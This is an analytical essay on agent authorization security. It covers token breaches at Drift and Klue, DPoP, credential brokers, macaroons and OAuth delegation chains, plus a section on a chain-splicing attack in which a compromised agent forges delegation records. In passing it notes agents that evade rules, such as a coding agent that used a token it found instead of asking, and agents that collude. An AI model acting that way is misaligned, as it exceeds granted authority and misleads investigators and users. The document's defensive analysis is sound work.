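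Klue reacted much faster than Salesloft. Salesforce notified it of suspicious activity on 12 June, and the same morning Klue disabled the affected servers and the GitHub tokens and replaced its OAuth credentials. According to *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026), ReliaQuest, a security firm and Klue customer, noticed first. Either way, the warning came from outside Klue and too late for many customers. FINRA lists more than a dozen organisations that confirmed they were affected.

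Several of them sell security products, including Huntress, BeyondTrust and the password manager LastPass. Their expertise couldn't protect tokens that another company was storing. LastPass reports that the intruder obtained tokens that Klue held "for many of its customers" and used them to reach LastPass customer data in Salesforce, but did not reach LastPass's own products or infrastructure.

Customers could control how much data a token gave access to. One of the files stolen from Huntress related to the payment company Stripe. It contained almost nothing, because Huntress had installed a Stripe connection in Salesforce but never used it. Huntress concluded that the intruder had exported everything the token could access. A market-intelligence product has no obvious need for payment records, so the token seems to have had more access than it needed. A company that did use the Stripe connection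 might have lost more.

### Tokens tied to a key

Drift and Klue stored bearer tokens. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which dates from 2023, is one standard way to make sender-constrained tokens instead. Alice's agent would use it as follows.

1. *Key pair.* The agent's software generates a private key and a matching public key. It can use the private key to sign data, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The private key never leaves the operator's systems.

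2. *Token request.* When the software exchanges the authorization code for a token, it also sends a short signed statement, called a proof, that includes the public key.

3. *Binding.* The authorization server checks the signature and computes a thumbprint of the public key:

   $$\text{thumbprint} = \text{BASE64URL}(\text{SHA-256}(\text{public key}))$$

   It records this thumbprint in the access token, which is now tied to the key.

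4. *API call.* For each request, the software signs a new proof and sends it with the token. The contents of a proof for changing Alice's meeting might be:

```json
{
  "jti": "f2c81a7e",
  "htm": "PATCH",
  "htu": "https://calendar.example.com/events/482",
  "iat": 1796469000,
  "ath": "fUHyO2r2Z3DZ53EsNrWBb0xWXoaNy59IiKCAqksmQEo"
}
```

5. *Check.* The calendar server verifies the signature and confirms that the public key matches the thumbprint in the token. It also checks that the proof is recent (`iat`) and is for this kind of request (`htm`), this address (`htu`) and this token (`ath`, a hash of the token). The server can remember the identifier in `jti` to reject a proof that somebody sends twice.

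A thief who copies the token can't produce a proof, and one who also copies a proof can at most repeat a request to the same address within a short time. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so it provides no evidence about the new date the agent asked for or whether Alice wanted it.

DPoP could have stopped the Drift theft, depending on where Drift kept its private key. Larsen and colleagues report that the intruder's requests came from rented cloud servers and from Tor, a network that hides a user's location. That means the intruder had copied the tokens and was using them elsewhere, which is what DPoP prevents. But the tokens came from Drift's cloud environment, and the software that used them would also have needed the private key. The intruder could have taken both if Drift had stored the key in a file next to the tokens. Keeping the key in a hardware module that signs data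 but never releases the key would have made the copied access tokens useless on their own.

Refresh tokens need separate protection. A vendor such as Drift must present a client secret whenever it uses a refresh token, and for such clients DPoP doesn't tie the refresh token to the vendor's key. The vendor can therefore replace its key without asking every customer to reconnect. But an intruder who has the refresh tokens and the client secret can also generate a new key and get access tokens tied to it, even if the original key is safe in hardware. To prevent this, the vendor has to prove its identity to the authorization server with a protected key too, instead of a secret that an intruder can copy.

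The Klue case is harder because the intruder's code ran inside the service that used the tokens. A hardware module would have signed proofs for that code just as it would have for Klue's own. DPoP would have forced the intruder to keep working through Klue's servers, so the access would have ended once Klue removed the code. (An intruder could sign some proofs in advance for later use, but the service receiving the proofs can prevent this by requiring each one to include a value it has just issued.) The episode lasted about a day, though, so a determined intruder could still have exported a lot of data.

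The same limit appeared earlier in Kerberos. Using a ticket has always required proving possession of its session key, but unconstrained delegation gives the server both the ticket and the key, so an intruder on the server can use them. DPoP also doesn't help against consent phishing, because the attacker's app legitimately holds its own token and key.

### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a program that stores credentials and uses them on an agent's behalf, so the agent never sees them. The MiniScope system works this way, as does the separate, non-AI program that Karp proposes. A broker might handle Alice's errand as follows.

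1. Alice connects her calendar and mailbox to the broker through the authorization-code flow. The broker receives the tokens and stores them in encrypted form in a vault, a database built for secrets.

2. The agent identifies itself to the broker with a short-lived credential of its own. Otsuka and colleagues describe systems that inspect a running process before issuing it a certificate, and version 1.21 of HashiCorp's Vault, a product for managing secrets, can issue identities of this kind.

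3. The agent asks the broker to move the meeting. The request specifies the event and the new date but contains no token.

4. The broker checks that this agent is working for Alice and that its rules permit the change.

5. The broker adds Alice's token, sends the request to the calendar server and passes the answer back to the agent.

Some brokers instead give the agent a short-lived token and let it contact the calendar server directly. This is faster and keeps Alice's data out of the broker, but the agent can leak the token, and the broker can no longer monitor what the agent does.

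A broker keeps tokens away from the model, so even a cleverly worded malicious invitation can't get the model to reveal one. With a broker, the coding agent at PocketOS would have had no token to find on the user's machine. Companies are adopting brokers for ordinary software too. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* lists a token broker among the controls the company introduced after a break-in.

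But a tricked agent can still ask the broker to email the attendee list to a stranger, and the broker will do it unless its rules restrict the recipients. Checking the agent's identity in step 2 doesn't prevent this. Otsuka and colleagues point out that such a check proves only that a trusted process is running, not what it will do next. A broker with many customers can also become a confused deputy, like the vendors that AWS's external ID is meant for, so it has to use its own records to determine which user an agent is working for.

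A broker also stores many users' credentials in one place. Drift and Klue both kept tokens for many customers and used them on request, although neither was selling a broker. An agent broker does the same for calendars, mailboxes and files all at once. Using one reduces what an intruder gains by breaking into the agent, but an intruder who breaks into the broker gets every user's credentials.

Intruders can also reach a specialised vault, as one did at LastPass. *LastPass Technologies Canada ULC*, from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, describes how an intruder in 2022 put malware on an engineer's home computer and eventually copied a backup of the main user database and customers' encrypted vaults from the company's AWS account. The passwords in those vaults still had some protection. LastPass encrypts them with a key derived from each customer's master password,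 which the company doesn't store, so the intruder had to guess the master passwords one customer at a time.

An agent broker can't easily copy this defence. Alice's agent may need her calendar token when she isn't there to type a password, so the broker has to be able to decrypt the token without her. An intruder with full control of the broker can then decrypt it too. Hardware modules can stop the intruder from copying the decryption key, but not from using it while they control the broker.

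The table compares the two defences, assuming that the broker sends requests itself and runs separately from the vendor's other software.

| What the intruder controls | Tokens tied to a key with DPoP | Credential broker |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the vendor's application data | Copied access tokens don't work without the key | The data contains no tokens |
| The vendor's running application | Can make requests until the vendor removes the intruder | Can make requests that the broker's rules allow |
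| The signing key, or the broker itself | Can use stolen tokens anywhere | Can use every customer's credentials |

In the second situation, which resembles Klue's, a broker has an advantage over DPoP because it can limit the number and kind of requests. Limiting Klue's service to a few hundred records an hour per customer would have slowed the export and drawn attention to it. Salesforce could enforce such a limit too, but it would have to know what is normal for each vendor.

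Whether pooling leaves people safer overall depends on how well they would look after their credentials otherwise. Suppose $n$ customers could each keep their own tokens, with a probability $p$ of losing them in a given year, or could entrust them to a broker that has a probability $q$ of losing them all. The expected number of customers affected per year is

$$\text{separate} = np \qquad \text{pooled} = nq$$

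With 700 customers, $p = 2\%$ and $q = 1\%$, an average of 14 customers' tokens are lost each year if customers hold their own, and seven if they use the broker. Customers who hold their own tokens lose them a few at a time, while the broker goes 99 years out of 100 without an incident and then loses the tokens of all 700 together. Investigators, insurers and the vendor's support staff would all have to deal with those losses in the same week.

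The calculation also treats $q$ as fixed, but a larger pool of credentials is worth more effort to an attacker. The Drift intruder spent months preparing, which would make little sense for one company's sales records. A broker therefore has to improve its security as it grows to keep $q$ from rising.

An operator can keep many of a broker's benefits while exposing fewer customers to any one break-in by dividing their credentials among separate stores, each with its own keys and administrators. With ten equal stores, one break-in reaches 70 customers instead of 700, provided that no single account can open them all. Klue's connection service handled every customer's tokens, so separate databases behind it would have made little difference. A large company can go further and run its own broker, so that a vendor has to ask the company's system for each use and never stores a token. Small businesses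 and people like Alice mostly can't do this, and they would probably also lose the most tokens if they kept them on their own computers.

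## Authority passed from agent to agent

Suppose Alice's meeting agent starts a drafting agent to write the email, and the drafting agent uses another company's translation agent to send a French version to two of the six attendees. Alice's permission to send mail has now reached an agent she has never heard of. Passing on authority received from someone else is called transitive delegation. The delegation chain here runs from Alice through the meeting agent and the drafting agent to the translation agent.

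A chain should guarantee two things. One is that authority never grows along the way. Attenuation means passing on only part of the authority one holds, and a system that supports it has to stop an agent from passing on more. If $K_i$ is the set of permissions at step $i$, the rule is

$$K_{i+1} \subseteq K_i \text{ for every step } i$$

The other guarantee is that authority actually passed along the recorded path. For example, if the record shows that the drafting agent authorised the translation agent, the drafting agent did authorise it.

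*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, a 2026 paper, uses the subset rule to prove that authority can't grow along a chain, however long. The proof is by induction. If $K_2$ lies within $K_1$ and $K_3$ lies within $K_2$, then $K_3$ lies within $K_1$, and the same reasoning applies to each later link. Alice can therefore limit every agent downstream, including those she doesn't know about, by limiting what she gives the meeting agent.

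The rule only sets an upper limit, though. If the meeting agent can delete Alice's calendar and each agent passes on everything it has, the translation agent can delete it too, and no agent has broken the rule. The rule also applies to only one chain at a time. A drafting agent that works for both Alice and Bob has permissions from each of them, and it can become a confused deputy even if permissions narrow correctly along both chains. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes calculating an agent's authority as the intersection of the permissions along the chain it is acting under. Bob's permissions would then not count when the agent works for Alice.

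### Why one guarantee doesn't provide the other

A system can enforce either guarantee without the other, as Alice's email shows.

| | The log records the true path | The log records a false path |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority narrows** | The translation agent can write only to two attendees, and the log names all three agents | The translation agent can write only to two attendees, but the log blames a different agent |
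| **Authority doesn't narrow** | The log names all three agents, but the translation agent can write to anyone | The translation agent can write to anyone, and the log blames a different agent |

Published designs have the same gaps. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes a proposal called HDP, in which the parties sign a record of how authority passed from a person to an agent. But HDP doesn't enforce the narrowing of authority across the developers and operators who supply the agent. Macaroons, a kind of token explained below, enforce narrowing but don't record how authority passed.

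To enforce narrowing, a system also has to know which of two permissions is wider. Ibrahim and Li point out that this requires an ordering of scopes, which depends on the subject matter. A calendar provider can tell that viewing events is narrower than editing them. It is harder to say whether "summarise this contract" is narrower than "read this folder", since a summary might go to people who aren't allowed to see the folder.

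### Cascaded authentication and restricted proxies

Computer scientists faced this problem in the 1980s, because one server often needs another server's help to finish a job. Karen Sollins proposed cascaded authentication in 1988, for tasks that pass through several parties who don't fully trust one another. Each party could add restrictions when it passed the credentials on. According to Neuman's *Proxy-Based Authorization and Accounting for Distributed Systems* (1993), the last server had to contact the authentication server to verify that the chain was authentic.

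Neuman's alternative was the restricted proxy, which the final server can verify without that extra call. A restricted proxy consists of a certificate and a key. The person granting access signs the certificate, which lists the restrictions, and the holder uses the key to prove that the certificate is theirs. To pass the proxy on, the holder writes a second certificate with further restrictions and a new key, and signs it with the old key. The next party gets both certificates but only the new key, so it can't remove the new restrictions.

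This design avoids the problem of comparing permissions. Nobody has to decide whether one scope is wider than another, because the final server simply requires a request to satisfy every restriction on the list. If $C_{i+1}$ is the set of actions that the new restriction allows, then

$$K_{i+1} = K_i \cap C_{i+1} \subseteq K_i$$

Adding a restriction to a credential can never expand the authority it grants. But the final server must be able to interpret every restriction, and must reject the request if it can't.

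Neuman distinguished bearer proxies from delegate proxies. Anyone with the key can use a bearer proxy, so a chain of them proves that the restrictions are intact but doesn't identify the intermediaries. A delegate proxy names the party that may use it. To pass the authority on, that party has to sign a further proxy in its own name, which leaves an audit trail.

Neuman compared this to a cheque. The payee endorses it and deposits it with their bank, which also endorses it and forwards it to the payer's bank. Each signature shows who handled the cheque and whom they passed it to. But neither an endorsement nor a delegate proxy can show that the signer was acting on a stranger's instructions.

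In the early versions, a proxy that used conventional cryptography, in which both sides share a secret key, worked at only one server. Kerberos could get around this with a proxy for its ticket-granting service, which let the holder obtain proxies with the same restrictions for other servers. Version 5 included a field where holders could add restrictions but not remove them.

### Proxy certificates for grid computing

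In grid computing, research institutions pool their computers, and a scientist's job may run overnight on machines in several countries. The job has to fetch data and start further jobs while she is asleep, but giving it her long-term private key would be reckless. *X.509 Proxy Certificate Profile* (Tuecke, 2004) sets out a standard for giving the job its own certificate. The scientist signs this proxy certificate with her long-term private key, and the job can use its own new key to sign another proxy certificate for the next job.

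A computer that receives the last certificate can follow the signatures back to the scientist without contacting a central server. Each certificate can contain a policy that restricts its use, and the holder can do only what every policy in the chain allows. A certificate can also limit how many more proxies can follow it in the chain, and a limit of zero allows none.

The signatures prove that the authority came from the scientist, but they don't reliably show which organisation received each proxy, because a proxy's name is derived from the scientist's name, usually with a number added. The standard left out a proposed field for tracing who had delegated to whom because there was no agreement on what it should contain. Someone who learned that one laboratory's machines had been compromised therefore couldn't necessarily tell which chains had passed through them.

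### Macaroons

Macaroons enforce the narrowing of authority with much simpler mathematics. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it. *Macaroons*, a 2014 paper by Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, introduced them as an improvement on web cookies, which are easy to steal and carry broad authority.

The construction uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short string. Anyone with the key can compute the string, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the key or work backwards from the string to the key. Suppose Alice's mail provider has a secret key $k$ and issues a macaroon with the identifier $id$, which lets the holder send mail as Alice. The provider computes the first signature:

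$$\sigma_0 = \text{HMAC}(k, id)$$

The meeting agent receives $id$ and $\sigma_0$. Before passing the macaroon to the drafting agent, it adds the caveat $c_1$, "only to the six attendees", and uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

$$\sigma_1 = \text{HMAC}(\sigma_0, c_1)$$

The drafting agent does the same with $c_2$, "only to Claire and Denis", before passing the macaroon to the translation agent:

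$$\sigma_2 = \text{HMAC}(\sigma_1, c_2)$$

Each agent passes on the identifier, the caveats and the newest signature, and withholds the older signatures.

| Agent | Text in its macaroon | Signature it has | To whom it can send mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting agent | $id$ | $\sigma_0$ | Anyone |
| Drafting agent | $id, c_1$ | $\sigma_1$ | Six attendees |
| Translation agent | $id, c_1, c_2$ | $\sigma_2$ | Claire and Denis |

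When the translation agent sends a message, the mail provider starts with $k$ and recomputes all three signatures. It accepts the macaroon if the last one matches, and then checks that the message satisfies both caveats.

Suppose the translation agent tries to write to all six attendees. It can delete $c_2$ from the text, but the provider will then require $\sigma_1$, which the agent doesn't have and can't calculate from $\sigma_2$. Replacing $c_2$ with a more permissive caveat also fails, because the agent would need $\sigma_1$ as the key. Adding a caveat that reads "to anyone" doesn't help, because the provider still enforces the earlier ones. But the agent can narrow the macaroon further, for example to Claire alone, by using $\sigma_2$ as the key for another caveat.

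The macaroon doesn't prove who narrowed it. The meeting agent has $\sigma_0$, so it can compute $\sigma_1$ and then $\sigma_2$. It could have written both caveats itself and given the macaroon directly to the translation agent. That macaroon would be bit-for-bit identical to the one that passed through the drafting agent. Adding the words "restricted by the drafting agent" wouldn't help, because the meeting agent could have written those too.

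*Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013), a formal study of the design, classes macaroons as bearer credentials. A caveat can require the holder to get confirmation from another service, such as proof of a login. Without such a caveat, a thief who copies a macaroon can use it, but only within its restrictions. The confirmation can establish who is using the macaroon, but not who wrote the restrictions.

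### Nested actors in OAuth

OAuth's token exchange records names but does little to enforce narrowing. In the standard by Jones and colleagues, each new actor's `act` claim can contain the previous one. After the meeting agent passes its authority to the drafting agent, the token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
  "scope": "mail.send",
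  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "drafting-agent@operator.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "meeting-agent@operator.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` identifies the current actor and the innermost identifies the earliest, so this token shows delegation from Alice to the meeting agent and then to the drafting agent.

Under the standard, a server deciding whether to allow a request may consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". Alice's mail provider may therefore refuse a request because the drafting agent sent it, but not because the meeting agent is listed as an earlier actor.

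The rule is sensible because the authorization server signs the whole token, but the meeting agent and the drafting agent don't sign their own steps. If the chain crosses several companies, each company's authorization server copies the history from the token it receives and can't independently check it. The mail provider can verify that the last server signed the list, but it has no evidence from the agents themselves.

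Jones and colleagues suggest scopes and short lifetimes to limit abuse, but leave it to the authorization server to decide what the new token permits. A server can provide attenuation by always issuing narrower tokens, but the standard also allows it to copy the old scope or issue a wider one.

### Chain splicing

At the end of February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya sent the OAuth working group's mailing list a write-up called *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*. It argues that an attacker can combine genuine tokens from two tasks into a record of a delegation that never happened.

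Suppose an attacker controls Alice's meeting agent, and Bob has an expenses agent that has only worked for him. The meeting agent legitimately has a token for Alice. If it also obtains a credential that identifies the expenses agent, it can present both to the authorization server. The server verifies that each is genuine, but the standard doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same task. It signs a new token that names Alice as the user, the expenses agent as the current actor and the meeting agent as the previous actor. A mail provider that receives this token sees a valid signature from a server it trusts.

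In the write-up's hospital example, an oncologist uses an agent that writes clinical notes, while a radiologist uses a separate chain that ends in an agent that generates reports. A splice could make it look as if the oncologist's agent had brought in the report generator, which might then get access to chemotherapy plans.

Five conditions have to hold:

1. The system uses nested `act` claims to record more than one hop.
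2. An attacker controls an intermediary that takes part in several chains.
3. That intermediary can present a user's token from one chain with an actor's credential from elsewhere.
4. The authorization server doesn't check that the two belong together.
5. Some service uses the history for more than information, for example to decide on access or to assign blame after an incident.

The attacker can get the expenses agent's credential in two ways, which lead to different failures. It might copy the credential from a log or from infrastructure that the agents share. The record is then false, because the expenses agent had nothing to do with Alice's errand. Or the expenses agent might collude with the meeting agent and hand over its credential. The meeting agent did then bring in the expenses agent, so the record is arguably accurate, but nobody with the right to approve that step did so. Signatures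 on each step would help when the attacker copied the credential, but colluding agents could still sign.

The write-up rates the flaw as critical for systems that rely on the history. That seems too strong for now, because its argument is based on the text of the standard and it reports no test on a running server. An attacker who can copy other agents' credentials can also do a lot of harm without splicing anything. But the standard does have a gap, which matters most to investigators. If Alice's mail provider finds the expenses agent in its log, it may spend days questioning Bob's staff about an agent that was never involved.

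### What the mailing list made of it

A false history can affect access because a splice puts the expenses agent in the outermost position, which identifies the current actor, and the standard lets servers base access decisions on that actor. This is a simpler answer than the write-up's to the objection that earlier actors are informational only. The write-up argues that companies will use in audits any identity information they log, and that some already use the history to check whether a person was involved.

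In a splice, only the agent is malicious, while the authorization server is honest and follows the rules. This answers another expected objection, that OAuth assumes a trustworthy authorization server and everything is lost anyway if an attacker controls it.

On the list, Ayesha Dissanayaka, who was working on a related draft for AI agents, agreed about the gap but saw a problem with closing it by making the authorization server enforce the `may_act` claim. An agent often discovers which helpers it needs only while it works. Listing every possible helper at the start would make tokens very large and require someone to foresee the whole chain.

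Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services was more sceptical and doubted that one rule could suit every authorization server. He thought each should decide how much risk to accept. He also pointed out that a chain of actors provides an audit trail but also discloses past dealings. In his view, any new requirements belonged in a separate draft, not in the token-exchange standard.

Lombardo also objected to Chhaya's main real-world example, CVE-2025-55241, the flaw in Microsoft's actor tokens. That flaw depended on an unsigned wrapper and a missing tenant check, whereas a spliced token has a valid signature, so the two problems have little in common. Chhaya conceded that the connection to splicing was "weaker than I originally framed it".

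The argument therefore lacks a known case of splicing in practice. Chhaya then made the more modest request that the specifications name these attacks, so that developers would at least consider them. As far as Chhaya knew, no mainstream authorization server checked the integrity of delegation chains, and a small software company was unlikely to think of it unprompted. The request is reasonable, and meeting it would take the working group little more than a few paragraphs.

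### Repairs

Dissanayaka suggested checking each new helper when an agent first needs it. The drafting agent would ask the authorization server for a token to use with the translation agent. The server would apply its policy, or notify Alice if the risk was high, and then issue a token addressed only to the translation agent. When exchanging tokens, the server would require the audience of Alice's token (`aud`) to match the subject of the acting agent's credential (`sub`). The expenses agent therefore couldn't use its own credential to exchange a token addressed to the meeting agent.

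Chhaya agreed that this match would block the basic splice but found ways around it. A malicious meeting agent could first ask for a token addressed to the expenses agent, and if the server issued one without checking, the match would succeed. Large services also run many copies of an agent, so a token addressed to "meeting-agent" may be presented with a credential for "meeting-agent-47". Chhaya therefore recommended matching the audience and checking permission at every step.

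| Repair | What it checks | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| `may_act` | The new actor is on a list of permitted ones | An attacker may control a permitted actor, and the list requires foresight |
| Audience match | Alice's token was meant for this actor | An agent can request a token for the wrong actor unless the server checks permission too |
| Approval at each hop | Policy or the user allows this helper | Every hop waits for the server, and an outage stops all delegation |
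| Signed steps | Each hop has its own signature | Tokens grow, and colluding agents can sign |

The write-up also proposes adding an audience to each nested `act` claim, so a recipient could check that every step connects to the next. This would require changing the existing standard, because Jones and colleagues specify that `aud` has no meaning inside `act`. Checking the audience at the exchange doesn't require changing the standard.

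### The actor-chain drafts

Several drafts from 2026 would make OAuth's record of the path authority takes more trustworthy. The most elaborate, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, gives each task an identifier that stays the same from start to finish. An agent joins the chain when it uses its authority to call another party, not when it merely receives a token.

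In the "declared" versions of the scheme, recipients rely on the authorization server's word for the chain. In the "verified" versions, each agent also signs a proof of its step, which covers the errand, the chain so far and the next recipient. The authorization server then combines the proof with a running summary of the earlier steps. In simplified form, with $H$ as a one-way function and $p_i$ as the proof of step $i$:

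$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, p_i)$$

If anyone later removes or alters a step, the summary no longer matches. This resembles the macaroon's chain of signatures, except that each agent signs with its own key, so the proof identifies the signer. An attacker trying to insert the expenses agent into Alice's errand would need that agent's signing key or its cooperation, not just a copied login token.

Either version can show the recipient the full chain, selected parts of it, or only the current actor. Withholding part of the chain responds to Lombardo's worry about disclosing past dealings, but a service can't base a decision on agents hidden from it. For example, Alice's mail provider needs to see the whole chain if it wants to refuse anything that has passed through an unknown company.

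In an earlier version, Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that a valid token proves one accepted path but doesn't rule out others. The token shows that the drafting agent authorised the translation agent, but the drafting agent may have authorised five other agents too. To reconstruct all the branches, an investigator has to collect the authorization servers' records for the errand.

*OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) takes a more modular approach. A receipt is a signed statement of which authorization server added a particular agent to the chain. In a companion draft by McGuinness, the agents themselves sign proofs of their steps in the chain and link those proofs together. A company could use receipts to find out which server accepted a suspicious step, and proofs to find out whether the agent took part in it. Both drafts build on McGuinness's earlier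 profile for naming actors consistently.

*OAuth Delegation Chain* (Liu, 2026) covers two guarantees. Each handoff between agents has to preserve what the user originally authorised and limit what the receiving agent may do.

None of these is a finished standard. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them, and all of these are close to expiring. Liu's draft expires on 8 December 2026, the one by Prasad and colleagues on 17 December, and McGuinness's drafts on receipts and proofs on 5 January 2027. The profile that McGuinness's two drafts build on was due to expire on 1 November 2026. A developer who adopts one of these drafts now may have to rewrite the software later.

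Some research designs for AI agents preserve the chain of delegation and prevent agents from widening their authority, without waiting for changes to OAuth. In *AgentCap* (2026), each delegating agent signs the grant it passes on, and the system treats any grant that widens authority as malformed. Before an action, the system checks every grant from the last agent back to the first, including whether any has been revoked. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds that several recent proposals agree on preserving the chain and narrowing authority at each hop, but cautions that this is an intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a consensus.

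### Whether to forbid re-delegation

Bucci and colleagues consider bans on passing authority to others an "anti-pattern" that makes systems less secure, though Alice might prefer such a ban for her meeting agent because it is simpler. An agent can get around the ban by sharing its credential, as Bob does in their example when he lends Carol his login. It can also relay requests, as when the drafting agent uses its own token to send what the translation agent tells it to. In both cases the mail provider's log shows only the drafting agent.

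Bucci and colleagues expect AI agents to evade bans more readily than people do, because agents have been known to get around rules to finish a task and don't fear punishment. They give no figures, but the PocketOS case is consistent with this, because the coding agent used a token it had found instead of stopping to ask.

They would instead let a delegator state a preference against re-delegation, which most recipients will respect unless they have a good reason not to. They also describe an experimental system called Voluntary Oblivious Compliance, which warned employees when a delegation broke company policy and let them go ahead if they gave a justification. The system suits employees, who may have to defend their reasons to a manager, but it is less suitable for agents because a language model can produce a plausible justification for almost anything.

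The case for limits is mostly about what happens when agents can delegate freely. If every agent starts $b$ helpers and the chain can be $d$ hops deep below the first agent, the number of helpers is

$$b + b^2 + \dots + b^d$$

If each agent delegates to three helpers, a limit of three hops allows 39 helpers, while a limit of six allows 1,092. A malicious document could mislead any of these programs, and each is one more for an investigator to trace. Narrowing the authority passed to each helper reduces the harm it can do but doesn't limit the number of helpers.

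Several designs therefore put a counter in the grant. *DelegateGuard* (2026) requires each new grant to have a lower count than its parent, and an agent whose counter has reached zero can't delegate. The design also limits the purpose, data, operations and destinations of each grant. In its example, an agent that summarises a confidential contract may start a helper to format the text. If the agent tries to let the helper send the result to an outside web address, the system rejects the grant before the helper receives anything.

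*Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six ceilings, including limits on delegation depth, irreversible effects and computing cost. The system fixes them when a session begins, and agents can't negotiate them. They can be lowered along the chain but not raised. The chain-splicing write-up recommends a maximum of three to five levels because shorter chains offer fewer places to splice.

The objection from Bucci and colleagues applies less to a depth limit than to a complete ban. An agent with two hops left can delegate properly, so it has little reason to share its credential with a helper. The objection applies again when the counter reaches zero. Relayed requests don't use up hops, so the counter limits the number of recorded grants but not the number of agents that influence the result.

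Whether a limit works therefore depends on who controls the agents' environment. Bucci and colleagues accept that only the most restrictive environments can prevent agents from sharing secrets and relaying requests. An operator can create one for its own agents by keeping credentials in a broker and routing all messages between agents through a gateway that records them. An agent that has reached its limit then has no secret to share, and the gateway can block or at least log a relayed request. The broker also relays requests, but the audit trail stays intact as long as the broker records which agent made each one.

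The operator has no such control over the translation company. If the operator forbids the drafting agent to delegate outside, the translation agent can still send its text back for the drafting agent to email, and the mail provider won't know that a second company was involved. For that delegation, Alice is better off with a recorded grant that covers two recipients and expires within minutes. The operator can still cap the number of helpers its own agents start.

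## Tracing an action to the agent and the person behind it

Suppose Alice's agent moves the meeting to Friday as she asked, but its email, which includes the full list of attendees, also goes to an outside address. To find out how this happened, Alice needs attribution, which means establishing which agent carried out an action and on whose authority.

People often confuse attribution with identification, which only supplies a name. Any program can write "meeting-agent" at the top of a request. Authentication proves that the sender has a right to the name, usually with a secret key. But if the operator signs with one key for all 10,000 of its customers, the signature doesn't show which customer the agent was working for. If the agent sends an email for Alice, attribution connects that email to one run of the agent and to the permission she gave it. Responsibility, or who must answer for the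 email, is a separate question that depends on laws and contracts.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. An agent isn't a legal entity, so its actions have to be traced to a person or company that is. Several parties may be involved, for example an employee who used the agent, the managers who reviewed its work and the company that employs them all.

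### What counts as "the agent"

"The agent" could mean the underlying model, the operator's product, a deployment of that product with particular instructions and tools, a running process, or a session with one user. Otsuka and colleagues draw similar distinctions and warn that mixing them up leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. The table shows how well each definition works for an agent that runs for four seconds, and for two copies of one product that work for Alice and Bob.

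| Level | Typical identifier | After the four seconds are over | Does it separate Alice's copy from Bob's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the model's weights | Still valid, but many companies may use the same model | No |
| Product | OAuth client identifier | Still valid, and leads to the operator | No |
| Deployment | Version, hash of the instructions, list of tools | Still valid, and shows how the operator had set up the agent | Only if their set-ups differ |
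| Process | Short-lived certificate | Useful only if somebody logged it in time | Yes, unless one process serves both |
| Session | Identifier for one user's exchange with the agent | Useful only if somebody logged it in time | Yes |

Only the session distinguishes Alice from Bob in every case. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) bases its proposal on the session. It defines an instance of an AI system by its user and its history of interaction, which is roughly one chat session. Two instances of the same product can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions, or because an attacker hijacked one of them.

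Sessions can also split. If Alice asks for a second draft of the email and continues with both versions, the session now has two branches with a shared history. Chan and colleagues would give each branch its own identifier, linked to the original. If she reopens a saved session, they would keep the old identifier, because the earlier exchange still affects what the agent does.

Identifiers at the other levels serve different purposes. If the operator introduced a bad instruction, the deployment identifier shows which other customers it affected. Bucci and colleagues ask whether an agent that starts afresh every hour and runs for a few seconds has one identity or many. An investigator would want a stable identifier to spot a fault that recurs every hour, and a new one for each run to find the run that did the damage.

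Actions are harder to trace when an agent serves a group. An agent in a team's chat channel may take instructions from five people with different permissions, and South reports that no popular protocol supports this. A session identifier traces an action only to the channel, so the log also has to record whose message prompted each action.

### Agent identifiers and the number of the car

Chan and colleagues propose an ID that contains a unique identifier for an agent instance and information about it, such as a description of the system, past incidents, and links to any agents that started it or that it started.

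They imagine an agent that malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Each forum can cancel the agent's token or block its internet address, but the agent can move to another forum, and a token from one service doesn't identify the agent at another. If the agent presents the same ID everywhere, the company running it receives several complaints about one instance and can shut it down.

In another scenario, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts sub-agents at several companies to place the calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its call records, so police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police might get there anyway by asking internet providers to trace addresses, so the IDs may only save time. The scammer could also choose companies that don't issue IDs, unless the telephone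 company refuses to connect agents without one.

Bucci and colleagues object that an agent's identifier is often irrelevant. If a car hits yours from behind at a traffic light, you want to know who was driving, not the car's serial number. An agent that runs for only seconds can never be the responsible party, and a malicious user whose agent you block can simply start another. In a companion paper, *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, Bucci, Caballero and Karp add that nobody can punish an agent. An investigator therefore needs to know who authorised the action and whether that authorisation was still valid when the agent used it.

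The objection is right about what an identifier is for, but it is most convincing when the driver stops after an accident. After a hit-and-run, the car's number may be the only way to find the driver. Chan and colleagues use the same comparison to argue for identifiers, since number plates and registries connect cars to people. A plate is useful because somebody keeps the registry, and an agent's identifier is likewise close to useless unless it leads to a record of who gave the agent its task. An identifier can also help to stop an agent that is still doing harm, which Bucci and colleagues accept.

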